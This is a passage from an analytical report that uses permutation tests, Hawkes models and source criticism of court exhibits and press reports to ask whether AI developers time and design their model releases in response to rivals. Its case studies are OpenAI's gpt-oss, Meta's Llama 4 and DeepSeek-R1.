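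The government lifted its curbs on Fable 5 about a week before GPT-5.6's public launch. Two competing companies' best models became widely available at nearly the same time, largely because officials had dealt with both. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities were discussing limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. A developer that expects such limits has good reason to publish its weights before the limits take effect, and several developers might do so in the same month. The prospect of limits could conceivably have affected Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 17 July, but showing this would take evidence that Moonshot expected them and changed its plans as a result.

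## Testing for response across many releases

Suppose two notable models come out within a fortnight of each other. Before asking whether one was an answer to the other, it helps to know how often this would happen if no developer paid any attention to its rivals. If notable releases fall at random at a rate of *N* a year, the probability that at least one lands within *d* days after a given date is:

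1 − exp(−*Nd*/365)

The expected number of releases in the window is *Nd*/365. If releases are independent, the probability that none occurs is exp(−*Nd*/365), and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula. With 30 releases a year and a window of 14 days, the expected number is 1.15 and the probability of at least one is about 68%. So most releases will be followed by another within 14 days even if no developer is responding to any other.

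The formula also shows how short a gap must be to be surprising. With 30 releases a year, the probability of a coincidence falls to 5% only for gaps of about 15 hours. A developer can change a price or reword an announcement in that time, but it can't train or properly test a model. So when any developer's release counts as a response, a gap short enough to be surprising is too short for most kinds of response.

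Naming one developer in advance makes coincidence much less likely. A company that publishes once a year has a 4% chance of doing so in a given fortnight. If OpenAI published an open-weight language model about once every five years, the chance that it would publish one within 197 days of R1 by coincidence was about 10%. But people usually name the developer after the release, because it published. If five developers that normally kept their models closed each had a 10% chance of publishing weights in that period, the chance that at least one would do so was 41%.

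### What counts as a notable release

The most carefully documented lists of release dates come from economists studying financial markets. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, list 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for major updates to the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An earlier version, which MIT Sloan describes, used 15 dates from five developers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also includes open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. His list has 47 models up to August 2025, 23 of them open. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, list 29 releases from five leading developers and 36 from others over roughly two years.

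The table applies the formula to each list.

| List | Releases a year | Within 7 days | Within 14 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi, 2024 | 7 | 13% | 24% | 44% |
| Andrews and Farboodi, 2025 | 16 | 26% | 46% | 73% |
| Björkegren, 2024 | 21 | 33% | 55% | 82% |
| Borri and colleagues, 2024–2026 | about 30 | 44% | 68% | 92% |

The first two rows use the same definition of a major release. Close pairs should have become about twice as common in 2025 simply because developers were releasing more models.

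The choice of list can also change the gap, so an analyst could choose one that makes the response to R1 look fast. The first release after R1 came two days later according to Borri and colleagues (ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro), ten days later according to Andrews and Farboodi (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash), and 30 days later according to Björkegren (xAI's Grok 3).

The lists sometimes give different release dates for the same model. Björkegren dates xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, and Andrews and Farboodi date it to 15 May. Part of the problem is that a release can have several dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) puts the announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July, a day earlier than some reports do, and the publication of its weights eleven days later. It recommends recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and when a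 given kind of user could run it. The rival's announcement date usually matters most for a claim about competitive response, because other developers can start reacting then.

Some researchers replace judgement with a rule. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses the day a model first appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, as its release date. These dates are easy to collect, and the sample includes 119 models with open weights, but a model may reach the marketplace after its developer has published it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) instead uses Epoch AI's archive of benchmark results to find the dates when a developer beat its own best score. Applying this rule still took some judgement. The study dropped four benchmarks, three of them because frequent resubmissions and minor model variants would have looked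 like new releases.

### Choosing the window afterwards

Trying several windows and reporting the best one is a milder form of choosing a window to fit a gap already seen. Someone who tests ten independent combinations of list and window, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

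Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, shows how easily a measurement window can be chosen to fit a known price movement. He compared share prices after the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, measuring the first reaction from 24 to 27 January 2025, starting four days after R1's release, and the second from 15 to 17 July 2026, starting a day before K3's. He chose these dates because market commentators reported that prices moved then. He acknowledges that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary and treats the results as descriptive, which seems right, since a window placed around a known fall in prices is bound to contain one.

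Fixing the window in advance helps, but the result can still depend on a single date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of whether academics evaluate outdated or weaker models, decided in advance to compare models released within 90 days of each other. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is 91 days from a related model's, and using that date lowered the median capability gap from 12.63 points to 8.54.

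A better safeguard is to report every window. In *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015) tested whether floods trigger epidemics, using windows from the same month up to 24 months. They found more coincidences than chance would produce for windows of up to three months and for windows of nine to 13 months. When they simulated unrelated floods and epidemics, so many windows looked significant less than once in 1,000 simulations.

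### Shuffling the dates

The formula assumes that releases arrive at a steady rate, which they don't. A permutation test partly avoids this problem by comparing the real calendar with thousands of artificial ones. Donges and colleagues used a similar test on floods and epidemics, giving every event a random date and repeating this 1,000 times. A test of AI releases could use the open-weight models on Björkegren's list for 2024 and work as follows.

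1. Fix the list, the window and the definition of a possible response. Here a release counts if a different developer publishes an open-weight model within the next 14 days.
2. Count the cases in the real calendar. There were 13 open-weight releases, and three of them qualify. Meta's Llama 3 followed Google's Gemma 1.1 after nine days, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 followed DeepSeek 2.5 after 13, and Meta's Llama 3.2 followed Qwen 2.5 after seven.
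3. Give each release a random date in the same year, keeping the number of releases by each developer, and count again.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. Andrews and Farboodi use 5,000 random calendars in their own permutation test.
5. Find the share of random calendars in which the count is at least as high as in the real one. This share is the *p*-value, and a small one means that coincidence alone would rarely produce so many close pairs.

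Chance alone would produce about four cases, so the real calendar has slightly fewer than expected. A binomial approximation suggests that roughly 80% of random calendars would contain three or more. The test therefore shows no sign that open-weight developers responded to one another within two weeks in 2024. But the test is weak, because with only 13 releases it would take eight cases to bring the *p*-value below 5%. It also can't detect responses that took longer than two weeks, which would include nearly all decisions to build a model.

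Andrews and Farboodi draw dates separately within each year, which allows for growth from one year to the next. *CoinCalc* (2016), a software package for this kind of analysis, draws dates from the whole period, which would make the crowded months of 2025 look like evidence of rivalry.

Random dates also don't reflect how each developer spaces its releases. A company that has just launched a flagship model rarely launches another the following week. In their second test, Andrews and Farboodi keep the release dates fixed and shift the whole series of bond yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. A study of rivalry could similarly shift OpenAI's entire calendar against DeepSeek's, which would preserve the gaps between each company's own releases while breaking any link between the two companies' timing.

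Andrews and Farboodi added this second test partly because their permutation test assumes that developers do not speed up releases in response to rivals. They needed that assumption to study bonds, but anyone studying developers would need to test it. Rejecting it would still not show that one release caused another. Donges and colleagues warn that floods and epidemics may both cluster in the rainy season, and releases that cluster before Lunar New Year would raise the same problem. Shuffling dates only within a season would help, but it would leave fewer dates to shuffle.

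### Modelling releases like earthquakes

A *Hawkes process* is a model of events that make further events more likely for a while, and seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, give its basic form. With the most common choice of shape, the rate of events at time *t* is:

rate(*t*) = *λ* + Σ *α* exp(−*β*(*t* − *T*ᵢ))

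The sum covers every earlier release, at times *T*ᵢ. The background rate *λ* is how often releases would occur if none triggered others. Each release raises the rate by *α*, and the increase fades at a speed set by *β*.

Fitting the model requires the release dates, the period they cover and a choice of shape for the fading influence, and it produces estimates of *λ*, *α* and *β*. These are usually the values with the highest likelihood, which give a high rate on the days when releases occurred and a low rate overall. Dividing *α* by *β* gives the *branching ratio*, which is the *r* in arguments about whether one open release leads to others. If there are 30 releases a year and the branching ratio is 0.2, about 24 would have happened anyway and six are responses, or responses to responses.

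A version for several developers estimates a separate influence in each direction between every pair, so DeepSeek can affect OpenAI more than OpenAI affects DeepSeek. Adding developers quickly requires more data than anyone has. Four developers have 16 possible influences, counting each developer's effect on itself, and Andrews and Farboodi's list has only 30 dates from which to estimate them. Laub and colleagues note that the fitting can also fail, or give results that depend on arbitrary starting values, when many different settings explain the data almost equally well.

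The usual shape also fits model releases poorly, because it assumes that a release has its greatest influence immediately, whereas a developer that begins a new model in response to a rival may need months to finish it. Laub and colleagues describe alternatives in which the influence builds before it fades, and others in which one event makes the next less likely, which would suit a developer that delays a launch because of a rival. None of these could be used to identify a release made in anticipation of a rival's, because the model lets only past events have an effect.

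Common causes are the biggest difficulty. Suppose cheaper chips lead five developers to publish in the same month. A model with a constant background rate can fit that month only by making each release trigger others, so the estimated branching ratio rises even though no developer responded to another. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) demonstrated this problem with simulations for a model of crime. Leaving out relevant local conditions led the model to overestimate both how likely crimes were to trigger further crimes and how long the effect lasted.

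A partial solution is to let the background rate vary with measured conditions, as *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026) does for plant disease. A model of AI releases could include conferences, holidays and the cost of computing, but it would still miss unmeasured causes. According to *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors* (2020), a Hawkes model also can't separate triggering from outside changes when the triggering takes as long as those changes or longer. Decisions to publish weights probably have this problem, since both the decisions and the policies or costs behind them develop over months. The method is more promising for launch dates and prices, which companies can change in days.

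### Airlines, drugs and disk drives

Management researchers studied competitive responses long before AI companies existed, and they often chose airlines because airlines make many moves that rivals can answer quickly. In *Action Characteristics as Predictors of Competitive Responses*, Chen, Smith and Grimm used trade press reports of American airlines' moves and rivals' responses to test whether features of a move predicted how many responses it drew and how long those responses took. A move drew more responses when it affected more competitors, and when the markets under attack mattered more to those competitors.

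Chen and MacMillan (1992), in *Nonresponse and Delayed-Response to Competitive Moves*, studied why competitors respond to some moves late or not at all. They examined how much the competitor depends on the market and how hard the original move is to undo, and publishing a model's weights is extremely hard to undo. Their attention to nonresponse also helps correct a bias in commentary on AI, which tends to record the releases that seemed to draw a response and omit the rest.

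The weakness of this approach is that coders rely on the press's judgement about what counts as a response. That judgement is probably sound when a fare cut on a particular route comes a day after a rival's. But the same procedure would have recorded gpt-oss as a response to competition as soon as a reporter called it one, and that is the claim that needs testing.

Studies of technology races have relied less on reporters. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson used internal data from ten drug companies on spending by research programme. If the companies were racing, their spending should have moved together, but the correlation was weak. Cockburn and Henderson thought that companies' own capabilities, the cost of changing course and shifts in scientific opportunity explained spending better. Josh Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997)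 followed disk-drive makers from 1971 to 1988 and found that companies trailing the leader were the most likely to improve their products, as one might expect in a race. Rivalry evidently matters more in some industries than in others. Internal spending records like those in the drug study would show when a developer committed to an open model far better than its release date does.

### What studies of AI releases measure

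The economists who compiled the lists of AI releases were studying investors. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major releases. Björkegren found that yields fell around closed releases but rose around open ones. Borri and colleagues found that shares whose prices tend to move with AI use beat the least exposed shares by 1.7% over the five days around a release by a leading developer. Investors can react to a model within minutes whether or not any rival changes its plans, so none of these results shows that developers respond to each other.

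Overlapping windows would cause even more trouble in a study of developers than in Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields. Their main windows run from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after it, and 24 February 2025 falls within six of them. They handle this with a regression that adds together the effects of nearby releases. Adding effects may be reasonable for bond yields, but a company either publishes a model or doesn't, and a model published that day would have several possible triggers.

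Two other studies come closer to the subject but do not test it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) measured users' reactions by comparing Reddit posts before and after releases. *Racing to Release* (2026) examined modified versions of open models on Hugging Face. Versions that took longer to appear or had more close competitors tended to receive less recognition from the community. This gives developers a reason to hurry, but the study does not show that any developer changed a release date because of another's release.

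Nobody seems to have published a direct statistical test of whether AI developers respond to one another's releases. Taboga writes that American developers responded to R1 partly by publishing open-weight models, but he infers this from the order of events, and one of his examples is Google's Gemma family, which began almost a year before R1. He is more careful about the new models that Anthropic and Google released soon after Kimi K3 in July 2026. Some commentators suspect that American developers keep finished models in reserve to release when a competitor does. Taboga says that the sequence fits this theory but that "no public evidence confirms it". If the theory is right, responses could follow within days, and a permutation test with a short window might detect them once there are enough releases to shuffle.

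## Weighing public statements, leaks and court documents

Release dates can't show why a company chose to publish, so most claims about competitive response depend on what people wrote or said. The quality of this evidence varies widely. For OpenAI, it includes a 2022 email in which Sam Altman proposed publishing a language model before a rival could. For Meta, it is largely an anonymous account of alarm inside the company six days after R1's release.

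### Five questions to ask of a source

A statement is strong evidence of a response only if its author would have been unlikely to make it otherwise. Five questions help to judge this:

1. Did the author write it before the decision or afterwards?
2. Who did the author expect to read it?
3. What did the author stand to gain?
4. How close was the author to the decision?
5. Who chose to make it public?

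The answers can differ even for two statements by the same person. In January 2026 a federal court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) collects highlights, including a diary entry in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. When a lawyer questioned him about this in a 2025 deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial), Brockman answered that his primary motivation was the mission and that money was secondary. Both statements may be true, but the diary is better evidence that money mattered to him, because he wrote it for himself and testified as a defendant with good reason to put the mission first.

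The table applies the questions to the sources that most often appear in arguments about AI releases.

| Source | When the author writes or speaks | Expected audience | Who makes it public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post | After the decision | Customers, officials and the press | The company | It gives the reasons the company wants people to hear |
| Interview | Usually after | The public | The speaker | Memory and self-image |
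| Anonymous report | Often during the events | A reporter | An employee and an editor | Readers can't judge how much the source knew |
| Leaked message | Before or during | Colleagues | Whoever leaked it | The rest of the conversation is usually missing |
| Court exhibit | Often before or during | Colleagues | The parties and the court | Lawyers chose it to settle a different question |

A launch post is good evidence of what a company published and on what terms, but poor evidence of why, because a company that had copied a rival would probably write much the same post as one that had ignored the rival.

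Testimony has some of the same problems as an interview, although lying under oath carries penalties. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had open-sourced its advanced Grok models. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, Musk answered, "No, but it will." If xAI publishes those models, his answer will be dated evidence of a prior plan. However, he gave it while accusing OpenAI of abandoning openness, when a plain "no" would have been embarrassing.

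### Altman's plan to publish before Stability

Stability AI, a London start-up, became famous in August 2022 by publishing the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. On 1 October, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about open-source strategy (excerpted in Willison, 2026). He wanted OpenAI to create a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3, its 2020 model, that people could run on their own computers, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded.

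Altman presumably reasoned that investors won't pay a start-up to build something OpenAI gives away, and that a start-up without money can't publish a better model the following year. Most arguments about races assume that one open release leads to others or has no effect on them. Altman was betting that OpenAI's release would prevent some, which would make *r*, the average number of further releases caused by each release, negative.

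Others at OpenAI discussed Stability in text messages that Heath quotes in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, The Verge's excerpt of his article. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, worried that the company was treating open source as a side show and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati replied that OpenAI was missing an opportunity to set standards for a growing group of developers. She wanted to put its technology in as many hands as possible, partly to maintain its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to getting a release out in a couple of weeks "at any cost" just because they had heard that Stability was open-sourcing a similar model.

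Murati therefore had competitive reasons for publishing but did not want a rumour about a competitor to set the date. If OpenAI had followed her advice, a release might have been a response to open competitors in general without Stability influencing its timing. Her message also shows that the pressure to hurry began with the rumour, so an analyst who counted the days from Stability's actual release would have started counting too late.

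Heath dates the messages only to 2022, so they may have come before or after Altman's email. They also don't identify the model Murati had in mind. It could have been the language model in the email, but OpenAI also published the weights of other kinds of model that year, including Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in September.

### What the 2022 documents can support

Altman's email does well on most of the five questions. He wrote it before any release, he ran the company, and he was addressing the people who oversaw it. He probably did not expect the public to read it, and it came out through a lawsuit in which he was a defendant.

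Altman's interest is harder to assess because he was trying to win the board's support. OpenAI's directors were responsible for a non-profit whose mission was to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and some of them worried about safety, so the argument that one modest release would stop others from publishing powerful models might have appealed to them. Altman may have believed it, or he may have chosen it as the argument most likely to persuade them. Either way, he considered pre-empting rivals a respectable enough reason to give his directors in writing.

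The email and the messages together are strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders saw open releases partly as a competitive tool and considered releasing a model in anticipation of a rival's. They were probably also reacting to Stability's earlier success with images, which made a language model from the same company a plausible threat.

None of this shows that OpenAI carried out the plan, and it published no GPT-3-level language model that year or the next. Meta gave researchers its first Llama model in February 2023, and Stability published a language model that April, so other developers did what Altman had hoped OpenAI would do first. OpenAI still kept its language models closed. Its chief executive had plainly stated a competitive motive, but that was not enough to produce a release. This is a good reason for caution when a motive is the only evidence of a competitive response.

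Altman's reason for hurrying no longer applied when OpenAI released gpt-oss 34 months later. People could already download many models much better than GPT-3, so OpenAI could not discourage anyone from being the first to publish one. The release is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was carrying out the same plan, even though the smaller model runs on a decent laptop. The company may have had a similar aim at a higher level of capability, but we would need a document from 2025 to show that.

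The 2022 email makes it more believable that competition influenced OpenAI's later decision to publish weights. But it also shows that OpenAI wanted to publish a language model more than two years before R1, and the May 2023 report suggests that it was preparing one by then. OpenAI was worried about Stability in 2022, so in 2025 it could as easily have been worried about Llama or Qwen as about R1. The email's likelihood ratio for a response to R1 in particular, as opposed to open competitors in general, is probably close to 1.

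OpenAI's circle had not always thought that openness would hurt competitors. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a January 2018 email in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google, continuing to do research in the open might simply help Google "for free". By October 2022, OpenAI was ahead of most start-ups, and Altman was proposing to give away a capability it had had for two years. The change makes sense if a company expects that releasing its best work would help larger rivals copy it, but that releasing older work would hurt smaller rivals that would otherwise sell something similar.

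### Why the lawsuit produced these documents

Musk's lawsuit brought out discussions of open source because the parties disagreed about whether OpenAI had promised it. In its original certificate of incorporation, from December 2015, OpenAI stated that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In April 2020 OpenAI amended this to a commitment to distribute the technology. OpenAI (2025) quotes both versions in a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial.

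The judge refused. Musk maintained that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. His lawyer later told the jury that OpenAI's leaders had failed to open-source their technology, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports. An email in which Altman discussed openness as a way to keep rivals from getting funded was therefore useful to Musk's side. If Musk had sued over the use of Tesla's engineers instead, the email might have stayed private.

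OpenAI also released documents that helped its own case. In March 2024, days after Musk first sued, it published emails in which he appeared to accept a gradual move away from open-source releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI uses Musk's emails to challenge his lawsuit* (2024). In another post, OpenAI arranged early emails in a timeline with its own commentary between them. Both the company and its trial lawyers used an exchange from January 2016, in which Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup." Nobody seems to dispute that the reply is genuine, but readers can't tell from one word how carefully Musk had considered the matter, or what he wrote about openness in emails that OpenAI had no reason to publish.

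Selection also makes a damaging sentence less surprising. Suppose, for illustration, that competition played no part in a decision, but that each internal message about it still had a 1 in 500 chance of containing a careless remark about beating a rival. With 1,000 messages to search, an opposing lawyer would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one:

1 − (499/500)^1000 ≈ 0.86

A stray remark found by searching thousands of messages is therefore weak evidence. Altman's email is stronger because he was setting out a plan and the reasons for it, which people usually do deliberately. The texts are closer to stray remarks, although they are somewhat stronger evidence because two people were seriously disagreeing about what to do.

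Further selection happens after lawyers find a document. OpenAI's motion contains long redactions. The court decides what to unseal, and journalists then pick the passages they think people will enjoy. Tech Emails, a newsletter that republishes executives' correspondence, lists 11 documents under Altman's name, mostly about his dealings with Musk. Someone who knew the case only from that list would think OpenAI's leaders spent very little time on competitors other than Google.

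Secondary accounts of court records can get dates wrong. KTVU's *Live updates* on the closing arguments dates the removal of "open source" from the certificate to 2022. OpenAI had changed the wording more than two years earlier, but the 2022 date puts the change in the same year as the Stability discussions and makes a connection look likely. The Verge attributes the amended wording to the certificate from December 2015, perhaps because the exhibit is a later version that repeats the original filing date. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* dates Musk's first lawsuit to February 2023, a year too early. An analyst who trusted that date might suspect that the lawsuit had prompted the open model OpenAI was reportedly preparing in May 2023. Anyone whose argument depends on the order of events should check the filing itself.

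### No exhibit on the gpt-oss decision

The trial began on 27 April 2026 and produced hundreds of pages of new exhibits, but none seems to cover OpenAI's 2025 decision to publish gpt-oss. Most of the exhibits on The Verge's list, which runs to 1 May, date from 2015 to 2023 and concern OpenAI's structure, funding and control. The list also seems to omit the Stability messages, which the court had unsealed in January. Documents attached to earlier filings and exhibits shown to a jury are separate collections, so searching one can miss documents in the other.

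Both sides had little legal reason to spend time on 2025. Musk wanted to show that OpenAI had broken promises made to him as a donor, and his donations had ended by 2020. OpenAI argued that he had missed a three-year deadline to sue, so what he knew years before R1 mattered a great deal. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The court never had to decide why OpenAI had become less open or why it later published weights again.

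Some exhibits date from early 2025. On 3 February, two weeks after R1's release, Musk texted Mark Zuckerberg to ask whether he would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property, and Musk's group made a formal offer a week later. Both became evidence because the parties were arguing about Musk's motives. OpenAI's executives may have been writing to each other about DeepSeek on the same days, but neither side would have had much use for those messages.

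The lack of a reported court document linking gpt-oss to R1 is very weak evidence that OpenAI wasn't responding to R1. Suppose OpenAI did publish gpt-oss because of R1, and that there was a 90% chance of somebody recording this in writing, a 20% chance of the parties exchanging the document in this lawsuit, a 30% chance of it then reaching the public file, and a 50% chance of a reporter noticing it. Multiplying these gives about 3%. Finding nothing would then be about 97% likely if OpenAI was responding to R1 and 100% likely if it wasn't, so someone who started at even odds should now put the chance that it was at just over 49%. The percentages are guesses, but any set that took account of what the lawsuit was about would give a similar result.

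People easily infer that a discussion never happened because the documents don't mention it. In a discussion of *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of messages released by the court and by OpenAI, one commenter concluded that leaders like those in the emails never meet to discuss rationally how their actions would affect the world, because recorded minutes contained no such talk and emails didn't refer to it. Another commenter called this overstated and pointed out that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and had met him. People discuss important things in person, and lawsuits rarely recover those conversations.

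### Meta's "war rooms" after R1

On 26 January 2025, The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers to figure out how*, summarised the report for Fortune the next day. Two teams would study how DeepSeek had cut the cost of training and running its models, so that Meta could do the same for Llama. A third would try to work out what training data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth would consider restructuring Llama to resemble DeepSeek's models. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform even the next version of Llama.

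The Information cited two employees with direct knowledge of Meta's efforts to catch up, but only one for what the teams would do. Both were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they worked on Llama's schedule or had heard about the teams from a colleague. An employee may also talk to a reporter to embarrass a manager or to win resources for a project. The account's advantage is that the sources spoke close to the events, before anyone knew what Llama 4 would look like.

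Meta neither confirmed nor denied the report. A spokesperson told The Information that the company regularly evaluated all competitive models and was excited about the upcoming release of Llama 4. Meta might well have given the same answer whether the report was accurate, exaggerated or wrong, so the statement is little evidence either way. It does offer a more ordinary explanation for the teams, that Meta studies every strong competitor.

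The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup Deepseek rattles US tech sector with superior efficiency* also described the four teams and added that Meta's AI division was in crisis mode. But The Decoder was relying on The Information too, so this was not independent confirmation. Three days after the original report, The New York Times ran a much more cheerful headline, *Meta Engineers See Vindication in DeepSeek's Apparent Breakthrough* (2025). Engineers at a company that had long championed open models could easily feel both vindicated by R1's openness and alarmed by its quality.

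Even if everything in the report is true, research into a rival's model doesn't show that Meta changed a release decision. Suppose Meta would have set up teams to do this research with probability 0.8 if DeepSeek went on to change Llama 4, and 0.6 if it did not. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, making the report no stronger as evidence than a release within 200 days. Meta was already publishing Llama's weights before R1, so R1 could have affected only the release date and the model's design.

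Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, 75 days after R1. Zuckerberg had already said that it could arrive in "early 2025", which Meta missed by five days if he meant the first quarter but may have met if he meant something looser. Meta could have delayed the model to improve it after seeing R1, or hurried to keep a date it would otherwise have missed. The release date doesn't support either explanation, because companies often miss announced dates by more than five days.

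Llama 4's design is consistent with a response to DeepSeek but doesn't establish one. It was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token and so needs less computation to run. DeepSeek's models worked this way and earlier Llama models did not, so the change matches what the fourth team was reportedly considering. But DeepSeek had been publishing mixture-of-experts models since early 2024, and the French company Mistral had released a popular one in December 2023, so Meta had plenty of time to adopt the idea before R1. Llama 4 was also not a reasoning model at launch, and reasoning was R1's most distinctive feature. A design document or training log dated before 20 January would show whether Meta had already chosen the architecture when its engineers went into the war rooms.

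## DeepSeek-R1 as a possible response to OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek-R1 may have been a response to OpenAI's o1, although most arguments about R1 treat it as the release that other companies were responding to. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model to reach the public, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, 130 days later and published its weights, which OpenAI had kept private for o1. The release fell on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and some commentators concluded that DeepSeek had picked the date for its effect on the United States.

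o1 could have prompted the research without influencing the open weights or the date, so each needs separate treatment.

| Date | Event | Days from o1's preview |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes DeepSeekMath, a paper that introduces the training method later used for R1 | about −220 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI previews o1 | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts R1-Lite-Preview online | 69 |
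| 25 December 2024 | The weights of DeepSeek-V3, the general model underneath R1, appear on Hugging Face | 104 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 | 130 |

### A training method older than o1

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in R1's case, and software gives each one a reward. The algorithm then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

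advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Older methods needed a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO doesn't need the second model, which saves a lot of memory.

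In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to V3's base model without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew much longer, although it was not rewarded for length. R1 is a more readable version made with extra rounds of training.

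DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train R1, in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. This rules out the simplest version of the claim, that DeepSeek took up reinforcement learning for mathematics because OpenAI had shown it worked. But R1 also needed rewards based on automatic checks, a large base model and very long answers. Guo and colleagues credit Junxiao Song, who worked with them, with both GRPO and the rule-based rewards for mathematics, but give no date for the rewards. GRPO's publication doesn't show that DeepSeek was already planning a model that would reason for thousands of words.

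### What o1 may have added

Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek started with two small models, of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and made no meaningful progress on AIME. The team saw substantial gains after moving to three larger models. One of these was a 32-billion-weight model from the Qwen2.5 family, which Alibaba released on 19 September 2024, a week after o1's preview, so at least the work with that model came after o1.

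The order matters because o1 would have been most useful to a team whose experiments were failing. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained o1, but it had shown that long reasoning improved results, which gave such a team a good reason to try again with a larger model. DeepSeek also ran a pilot on a model of about 30 billion weights before committing to the full-sized one. If the pilot used the Qwen model, which seems likely given the size, DeepSeek made its largest commitment to the method after seeing o1. But one of the three larger models was DeepSeek's own V2, available since May, so the first success could have come earlier.

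Guo and colleagues write that, "prior to the launch" of o1, they ran experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model released in August 2024. Read literally, this means DeepSeek was already doing large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning before September, but the passage is weak evidence of that without the training logs. The stated purpose was to use a base model that could not have seen any text written by a reasoning model, which required only the base model to predate o1. The results also include scores on AIME 2025, a competition held in February 2025, so some of the testing came after R1's release. The experiment could have been run in August 2024, or months later to answer a sceptical reviewer.

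The team's other failed experiments are about as ambiguous. They tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and using a tree search like that of the Go program AlphaGo. A team guessing how o1 worked might try either. But DeepSeekMath had already examined rewards for individual steps, and AlphaGo had been famous for years.

The timing of other developers' models is better evidence that o1 mattered. Alibaba's QwQ had come out in November, and Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Three Chinese developers announced reasoning models within little more than four months of o1's preview, which suggests that they had learned something from it. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was already an active area, so some of these models would have appeared anyway, though perhaps not so close together.

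o1 certainly shaped how DeepSeek presented the work. When DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, its first claim was performance at the level of o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. The announcement also showed scores rising as the model reasoned for longer. The full R1 paper compares the model with the version of o1 dated 17 December. This is weak evidence about the origin of the project, since any company releasing a reasoning model that winter would have compared it with the only famous one.

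DeepSeek's models may also have learned from text written by OpenAI's models. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the paper published in Nature, acknowledges that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies that DeepSeek included them deliberately. In *DeepSeek v3*, Willison found that the model at first described itself as based on GPT-4. However, V3's base model has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so its training data should contain little or nothing written by o1. Learning from a rival's text is also different from responding to the rival's release.

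### Fitting the work into 130 days

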